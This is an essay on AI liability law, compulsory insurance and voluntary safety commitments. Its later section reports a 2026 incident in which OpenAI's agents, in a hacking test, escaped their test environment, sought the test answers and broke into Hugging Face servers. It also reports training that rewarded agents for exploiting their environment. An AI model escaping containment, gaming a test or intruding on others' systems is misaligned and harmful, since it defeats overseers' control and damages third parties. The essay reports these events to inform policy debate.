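Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $200 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance.

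| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | 0.1% × $2 trillion = $2 billion | 0.05% × $2 trillion = $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | 0.1% × $200 billion = $200 million | 0.05% × $200 billion = $100 million | $100 million |

The precaution would cost the developer $300 million and be worth $1 billion to society, but it would save the developer only $100 million, so the developer declines to take it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $600 billion to lose. The developer has a strong reason to avoid ruin, but its owners lose nothing more once the harm passes $200 billion.

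The table assumes strict liability. Negligence gives a stronger incentive in this case, because a developer that took the precaution would have acted reasonably and would owe nothing after a disaster. The developer would save the whole $200 million, which is still less than $300 million. Even that saving depends on whether victims could prove that the precaution was missing.

One response is to make other frontier AI developers pay the damages that the company that caused the harm cannot. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed this in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals. Thomas objects that developers would end up negotiating safety rules in private, without public participation.

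### Paying for the catastrophe in advance

Weil would instead charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe while they can still pay. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil faults current American law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for seldom letting courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability and make punitive damages much easier to obtain. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, developers would also have to buy liability insurance in amounts that rise with their models' dangerous abilities.

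Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes also awarding them after a near miss, a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. Under this proposal, if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the chance that the escape could have ended far worse.

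In the example, the developer creates $2 billion of expected harm a year but expects to pay $200 million, which leaves $1.8 billion uncovered. Suppose the same weakness causes a near miss in one year out of ten. Punitive damages of $18 billion per near miss would cover the gap, since 10% × $18 billion = $1.8 billion. If the $300 million precaution also halved the chance of a near miss, it would now save the developer $900 million in expected punitive damages on top of the earlier $100 million, so the developer would take it.

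With these figures, this works only if near misses happen at least nine times as often as catastrophes. If they were as rare as catastrophes, each award would have to be $1.8 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Agents that escape control will probably cause many small accidents before a large one, but an engineered pandemic might come without warning.

A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. An estimate of 0.01% instead of 0.1% would cut the award from $18 billion to $1.8 billion, and AI experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be lawful. If the hospital lost $50 million, an award of $18 billion would be 360 times its loss.

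Thomas adds that legislators or judges would have to define a near miss and set limits on damages, and could not revise their definitions as fast as the models change. This seems a smaller problem than estimating the odds, because a broad definition could cover models that do not exist yet.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. A $50 million patch that did this would save the developer $1.8 billion in punitive damages. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies could have this incentive. Weil proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. The principle is sound, but judges would have to estimate a second quantity,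 the strength of that link, with little evidence.

The prospect of an $18 billion award also gives developers a strong reason to hide a near miss. Weil's scheme would therefore depend on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which California's SB 53 provides only in part. Punitive damages look most useful for escaped agents, which are harder to hide because they often leave traces on other people's computers.

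### Capping liability or trading it away

Some critics think developers should be liable for less than the full harm, because developers collect only part of the benefit their models create. A model that speeds up medical research, for example, may be worth far more to patients than the developer can charge for it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm might therefore withhold a useful model. Critics also fear that juries will judge a decision by its outcome, and that developers will have to pay damages for users' crimes because the criminals have no money.

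A cap on damages would make liability more predictable, but it would worsen the judgment-proof problem. If the law limited the developer in the example to $50 billion in damages, the precaution would save it only $25 million. A cap therefore makes sense only if a regulator can order the precaution directly.

Others propose protecting developers from lawsuits if they comply with safety standards, as in Ball's plan for certified developers. The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over the use of their models by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. In return, developers would publish technical documents about the models.

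The value of such a trade depends on the standard developers must meet. Because SB 53 allows lenient plans, complying with it is poor evidence that a developer was careful. A developer would have a better claim to protection if a competent agency had reviewed its full safety case. Even then, the protection should not cover dangers that the developer knew about and the agency did not, because liability is most useful where developers know more than the state.

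### The lawsuits against OpenAI and its rivals

The Hugging Face break-in has led to several lawsuits, but they are poor tests of whether developers must pay for harm. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST sued on its own behalf and asked for an injunction, a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, though Duball called the suit a class action. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident.

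A California law in force since January bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. But the computer crime law that the nonprofit LASST accuses OpenAI of violating covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission. OpenAI says it learned of the breach from Hugging Face days later. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind, while OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

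California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has.

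Four nonprofits have made a broader claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also lists incidents at other companies, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

These plaintiffs mainly want judges to change how developers test their models. A judge who granted an injunction would have to decide what counts as adequate containment, as a regulator would, but without a regulator's staff.

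Florida's suit is closer to ordinary liability. In June, Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for damages over harms from ChatGPT, with claims that include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). In September, he also asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

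Anthropic warned investors about similar claims in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It said the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when its agents cause harm. It also said the law has not settled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The caps would not normally bind people who had signed no contract with Anthropic.

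Anthropic's public filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's lawyers clearly take liability seriously, but this is weak evidence that liability makes the models safer, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

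### Europe's choice of product liability

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts presume, in some negligence cases, that a company's breach of a safety duty had caused the AI's harmful output, and it would have let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

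The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which member states must apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes it too hard to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume it once the victim has shown it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and member states may no longer cap a company's total liability.

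These changes should help people who could not otherwise find out what went wrong inside a model. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, such as death, injury and damage to private property. The dead patient's family could use the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its computers. The new rules also do not ensure that a company would have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

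### Whether damages would make the executives wait

Under liability, the executives with the unfinished filters would have to weigh the compensation they might owe against six weeks of lost sales. They would probably wait to finish the filters only if they expected victims to trace much of the harm to their model.

Under negligence law, the engineers' request for more time would again be evidence against the company, so managers might tell staff not to put their doubts in writing. Strict liability gives managers less reason to do this, because victims could win without that evidence.

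Ordinary tort law partly addresses the race between developers, although Thomas says it does not. A careful company's rival would owe the same damages for the same harm, so it would also have to consider those damages. But a rival with few assets would have less to lose from a disaster, and so more reason to launch first.

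## The case for insurance, and the risks insurers will not carry

A developer facing liability may hope never to pay, but if it has to buy insurance, it pays for the risk every year, before anything has gone wrong. The insurer has to pay for accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. Supporters therefore see insurers as private regulators that lose money when they make mistakes.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

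Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, made the best-known case for this idea in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Their shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, describes the main tools:

- Insurers price risk. American car insurers often take 20% off the premium for theft-tracking devices.
- They inspect. Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to examine the construction and the disposal of waste.
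- They set conditions. Some property insurers require stricter safety standards than local building codes do.
- They refuse cover, or refuse to pay a client who lied on the application.
- They fund research. Car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests new models.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that an agency can misjudge a risk without paying for the harm, whereas an insurer that keeps doing so will go out of business. An agency also tends to impose one safeguard on everybody, while an insurer can let each client choose between adopting the safeguard and paying a higher premium. This choice is less attractive for catastrophic risks, because a rich developer could pay the premium and skip the safeguard.

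Insurance can also make companies careless. Suppose again that a $10 million improvement to a model's filters would prevent $50 million of expected fraud. If a policy covered all the fraud and the premium didn't depend on the filters, the developer would gain nothing from the improvement. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will pay. If the insurer could check the filters and cut the premium by $50 million once they were improved, the developer would make the improvement.

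Insurers also worry about adverse selection, in which the riskiest buyers are the keenest to insure. Their claims push up premiums, and careful companies may then drop their cover. Trout points out that the opposite can happen, when cautious people insure and overconfident ones don't. It is unclear whether companies behave this way, but if they do, the most reckless developers might be the least likely to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance would deal with both problems, since no developer could opt out.

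### Preventing harm or only limiting the damage

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think that Ben-Shahar and Logue claim too much, and that insurers mostly offset the carelessness that insurance itself creates. A driver with a deductible, the part of a loss that the client pays, is more careful than one with full cover, but no more careful than one with no insurance. They also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in safety, because an insurer that spends money making a client safer may lose that client to a rival with a lower premium.

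Liability insurers can also save money by preventing successful lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept secret what they knew about clients' security failures. This secrecy makes the clients cheaper to insure but leaves other people less safe.

The evidence on whether insurance reduces risk is mixed. According to Trout, American drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer, but another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Insurance against minor, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase it, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce them. Abraham and Schwarcz may well be right about most kinds of insurance, and Ben-Shahar and Logue about rare, severe accidents, but insurers are least willing to cover those accidents.

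### When insurance works, and whether frontier AI qualifies

Trout tries to settle the argument by asking how careless an industry would be without insurance, and whether insurers would correct that carelessness.

Trout finds the most room for improvement in large accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers leave a developer whose product keeps failing them, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. Outsiders have no such influence over a company whose model escapes during testing. Several pressures also push frontier developers towards taking too little care:

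- A start-up that falls behind its rivals may fail long before any disaster happens.
- Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results.
- One company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant did for American nuclear power.
- Young companies with optimistic founders tend to underestimate rare disasters.

Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay mattered less than these pressures. Private insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which Google or Microsoft could pay themselves. Trout was less sure about the start-ups in 2025, but thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors.

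For larger disasters, $20 billion of cover makes little difference. The developer in the earlier example, which had $200 billion in assets, declined a $300 million precaution that would have halved its 0.1% annual chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. With $20 billion of insurance, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer a combined 0.05% × $220 billion = $110 million a year, up from $100 million for the developer alone. The insurer's share is only $10 million, so it would have little financial reason to insist on the precaution either.

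Whether insurers would correct the carelessness depends on the clients, the risk, the insurer and the market. Frontier AI meets only some of Trout's conditions.

| Insurers do more to reduce harm when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| They have a few large corporate clients | Yes |
| Large policies expose them to disasters, so they cannot simply wait and learn from claims | Not by default, because policies exclude many disasters |
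| The law assigns liability clearly, preferably without proof of fault | No; there is almost no relevant case law |
| Harm appears quickly and has a traceable cause | Sometimes |
| The technology and attackers' methods change slowly | No |
| A specialist insurer, ideally one its clients own, has the market to itself | Not yet, but a law could create one |

In negligence cases, courts often judge a company's care by what the rest of its industry does. An insurer that covered every developer would therefore want the worst ones to catch up, but might resist research that raised the standard for all of them. Strict liability removes that reason to resist because it doesn't depend on fault.

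Trout proposes a "narrow, deep, and restrictive" insurance mandate. Only frontier developers would have to insure, and only against named catastrophic risks. They would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more, and the policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout would require a financially strong insurer and ban captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive would be unlikely to overrule the parent's executives.

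Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6–10% of that amount, compared with the usual 0.05–0.5% for cyber insurance. Trout expects nobody to offer a policy above about $500 million. The government should therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If developers refused, it should threaten to make insurance companies jointly cover them, probably at a higher price. Either arrangement would give the insurer a strong reason to study the risk, and a mutual could borrow engineers from its members.

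Trout contrasts this with a mandate that covers many companies but requires only about $100 million of insurance from each. Under such a mandate, insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, the largest developers would use their captive insurers, and little would change.

The mandate is well designed for accidents costing a few billion dollars. A mutual with $2 billion at stake would gain nothing from making a $2 trillion disaster less severe, as long as the damage still exceeded $2 billion. Trout expects that raising limits would eventually add little to safety efforts, which may be true when the same precaution prevents both small and large accidents but seems less likely for biological weapons. A mutual would also share the main weakness of an industry-funded regulator, because the developers that choose its board might prefer lenient conditions.

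Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical. They object that insurers will struggle to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and Trout accepts that the difficulty is real. Insurers could still charge more for larger operations or riskier uses, which would at least discourage companies from deploying models too widely. They could also require particular protections, such as defences against hidden instructions that hijack a model.

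### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants at first because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and limited what the industry would have to pay. Congress has since extended the act by 40 years (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40 Year Extension for Price Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

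| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for annual premiums | $500 million per site |
| Shared industry layer | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total, plus a possible 5% surcharge |
| Damage above the cap of about $16 billion | Whoever Congress decides should pay; otherwise the victims bear the loss | The act sets no amount |

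The figure for private insurance comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and the figures for the shared layer come from its *Nuclear Insurance*. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that this limit could delay payments to the public. Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

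The private insurers formed a specialist pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers and adjusts premiums after inspections. The pool seems to have understood the risk fairly well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. An official report had estimated once in 20,000 years, but a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

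But insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The plant's owners were already insured, and since 1975 the shared layer had given every nuclear plant owner a financial interest in its competitors' safety. The industry began serious peer inspections only after the accident. Trout suspects that a bill after an accident does less to change behaviour than a premium paid in advance. Proposals to make AI developers share the cost of each other's disasters could fail in the same way.

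The insurers' contribution is also hard to separate from the government's, because federal inspectors watch the plants closely. Thomas adds that the private layer is small compared with the $750 million to $2 billion of cover that a single commercial aircraft carries. No American nuclear accident has exceeded the private layer, so nobody knows how well the shared layer would work.

A dozen AI developers paying $158 million each would raise only about $1.9 billion. They could afford much more, and $25 billion each would raise $300 billion. But a disaster that costly might destroy investors' confidence in all of them just when they had to pay.

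### What cyber insurers missed and what they improved

Cyber insurance may be a better guide to insuring AI because hackers' methods also change quickly. In the 2010s, some insurers discovered that ordinary policies might require them to cover losses from hacking, a problem they called "silent cyber". They then failed to foresee that hackers would benefit when millions of people began working from home during the pandemic. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices.

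Insurers have been better at predicting total losses in other years. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet claims took only 32.4% of cyber premiums that year, according to figures Trout cites. Insurers usually aim for 40–60%. The 32.4% slightly understates their losses, because the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, not cyber policies. Most cyber policies also have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

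Insurers are worse at judging individual clients. Thomas explains that data on a company's defences is proprietary, hard to interpret and soon out of date. After decades of failure, insurers reduced their clients' risk, mostly by making them install software updates promptly and use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard.

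The measures cyber insurers required were old and cheap, but many companies had neglected them. AI insurers could similarly require every developer to protect its model weights and restrict what its agents can reach during tests. Cyber insurance offers less reason to think AI insurers could judge whether a new model's filters would stop an expert from building a weapon.

### What insurers will cover

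Insurance brokers told Trout in 2025 that existing business policies would probably cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false information from a chatbot or a copyright violation. Few policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurers have since been clarifying their wording. By November 2025 Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

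Specialist sellers, including the start-ups Armilla AI and Testudo and established insurers such as Munich Re, hope to fill the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers insurance and a standard for AI agents. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares the idea to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. All three run AIUC or work with it. Trout is more cautious in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, where he asks whether outside checks will turn into box-ticking.

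When Trout surveyed these products in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that ordinary policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also cap the payment for each claim. A developer whose model shut down a power grid would therefore probably have to pay most of the cost itself.

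A larger market would depend on liability law. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company has no reason to insure against damages that no court would award. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is responsible. California's SB 53 does not settle that question, and it does not require developers to buy insurance.

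### What compulsory cover would add

Under a rule like Trout's, the developer whose filters against cyberattacks need six more weeks could not legally release its model without insurance. The insurer could make it wait or charge it much more to launch early, whereas under the White House accord the developer could ignore an auditor's doubts. The rival would face the same conditions if both companies had the same insurer.

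California would probably gain the most from insurance. The state cannot object to a lenient safety plan, but an insurer could, because it would pay for the accidents that the plan failed to prevent. The premium might also matter more than the state's fines. At 6% of the insured amount, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year. A 10% surcharge would add $12 million, while SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

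A self-regulatory organisation would gain less from a mutual insurer, which would have the same members and repeat some of the same inspections. An agency with a veto would gain a second opinion from the insurer. If the insurer wanted three times the usual premium for a model that the agency was about to approve, officials should ask why. But officials might come to rely on the insurer and let their own expertise decline, a danger Trout acknowledges.

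Compulsory cover would also give victims of a smaller developer some assurance of payment. If an insurer refused to pay because the developer had launched with unfinished filters, the victims would bear the loss for the developer's failure. The law should make the insurer pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer.

### Losses beyond the insurers' capital

Insurers can cover a large loss if most of their other clients are safe that year, but not one that exceeds their capital, however high the premium. The capital backing all property and casualty insurance in the United States, which includes home and car insurance, is about $1.1 trillion. The $2 trillion disaster in the earlier example would use it all up and leave almost half the damage unpaid.

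Insurers may also withdraw after a much smaller shock. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, standard commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover as it had before. The government had to intervene before insurers would offer affordable cover again.

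After an AI catastrophe, the government would have to treat the injured and restore essential services whether or not it had promised to. It is therefore already the insurer of last resort, but it collects no premium. This creates moral hazard because developers can leave part of the cost of a disaster to taxpayers.

Trout suggests charging developers a fee for the risk that private insurers will not cover. In the example, the developer's assets and insurance would pay for $220 billion of the $2 trillion in harm. The fee would be 0.1% of the remaining $1.78 trillion, or $1.78 billion a year. If the $300 million precaution halved the risk, it would reduce the fee by $890 million and the amount spent on damages and premiums by $110 million. The developer would take the precaution because the total saving of $1 billion a year would exceed its cost.

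A fee based on estimated risk could discourage developers from taking even risks of human extinction, for which no compensation is possible. But officials would have to estimate a risk of, say, 0.1% and recognise when a precaution had halved it. They would need much the same knowledge of the models as an agency deciding whether to allow a release.

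## Whether developers keep their safety promises

Outside controls such as insurance and licensing would matter less if developers reliably kept their safety promises. Developers have been making these promises publicly since 2023, and researchers have tried to track whether they keep them.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and 16 had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses. Two researchers each answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

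The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so poor security could undo most of the other safeguards.

These figures don't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company that scored zero on another may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies are especially likely to withhold details of how they secure model weights, because a detailed description would help thieves.

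Other scores overstate the companies' performance. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half the companies had nothing to label because they made no image or sound models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

One problem is that the pledges were vague. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which could mean many things. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. Even then, readers could not tell from a score whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

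### Grades from the AI Safety Index

None of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) earned more than a C+ overall. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then assigned the grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Plans for existential risk |
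|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The experts judged how good each company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises, so a company that promised nothing could still fail. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. One measures endorsement of a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another measures whether the company answered the institute's survey.

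OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead both rankings. They may be more careful than the others, or they may just document their work better. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

### Promises that companies withdrew

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

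Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety promises has drawn the most criticism. The company now promises only to consider a pause, and its decision would depend partly on what competitors were doing.

Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. This is a serious reason, but the company already had fast-moving rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested in this way. In the company's defence, it announced the change publicly, and no government had made its rivals accept a similar limit. One of the index's reviewers nevertheless thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", since each developer can now point to the others' exceptions to justify its own.

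In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had cut the time and money it spent on safety testing, giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months in the past. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can cover more in a day than people can, and OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so it broke no explicit commitment by shortening it. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely inside the company.

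In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. The company had switched off the usual filters to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI (2026), the models left their test environment and searched for the answers to the test. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

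| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees warn executives that OpenAI is not monitoring its newest models properly during tests |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
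| 19 July | OpenAI's agents start breaking into the company's own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name the attacker because the company did not yet know who it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure.

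The main AI safety laws did little to reveal the breach. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains that the state's SB 53 did not apply to it. The EU's enforcement powers over frontier models began only on 2 August. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the public might have had to rely on OpenAI to disclose it voluntarily.

OpenAI employees warned in emails seen by the *New York Times* that the company wasn't doing enough about security. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees say the company added no extra security afterward.

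OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its development work and recognised that it needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* story.

OpenAI's own technical report makes the employees' account more believable. In it, the company acknowledges that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. The company also disclosed that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

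A company that manages its own safety depends on employees who are willing to report problems. In early October OpenAI fired three employees, who say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be slower to raise concerns.

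OpenAI behaved better once the breach was public. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53. The state still sued OpenAI in November.

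The breach may not have broken any promise in OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Companies had also promised the White House that they would test their models' hacking abilities before release, and OpenAI was running such a test when it lost control. A developer can therefore keep its promises and still cause harm it did not anticipate when it made them.

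The breach also shows the limits of scores based on public documents. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment in the AI Safety Index. The index covered evidence up to a date shortly after OpenAI staff had seen models get out of a test, but the reviewers had no way of knowing this. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

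### When developers accepted a cost

Developers have sometimes given up sales or performance for safety when no law required it. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic could have sold the model widely in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners. It released a successor with more safeguards to the public in June.

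Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing the material was more valuable than adding a filter, because Moonshot later published the weights, and users can remove a filter from a model they run themselves.

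The sacrifice was still fairly small, because the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. In early December the new model led open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Together with OpenAI's delay of Astra, these cases suggest that developers will accept delays of weeks or months, or a modest loss of performance. The developer in the recurring example might well wait the six more weeks its filters need. A pause with no end date would be a far greater sacrifice, and the leading American companies have weakened their promise to accept one.

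### What chemical companies did without penalties

Other industries provide better evidence about self-regulation, because researchers have measured its results instead of counting documents. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and required its members to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other dangers. In the early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that didn't.

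Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that federal law required plants to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better image.

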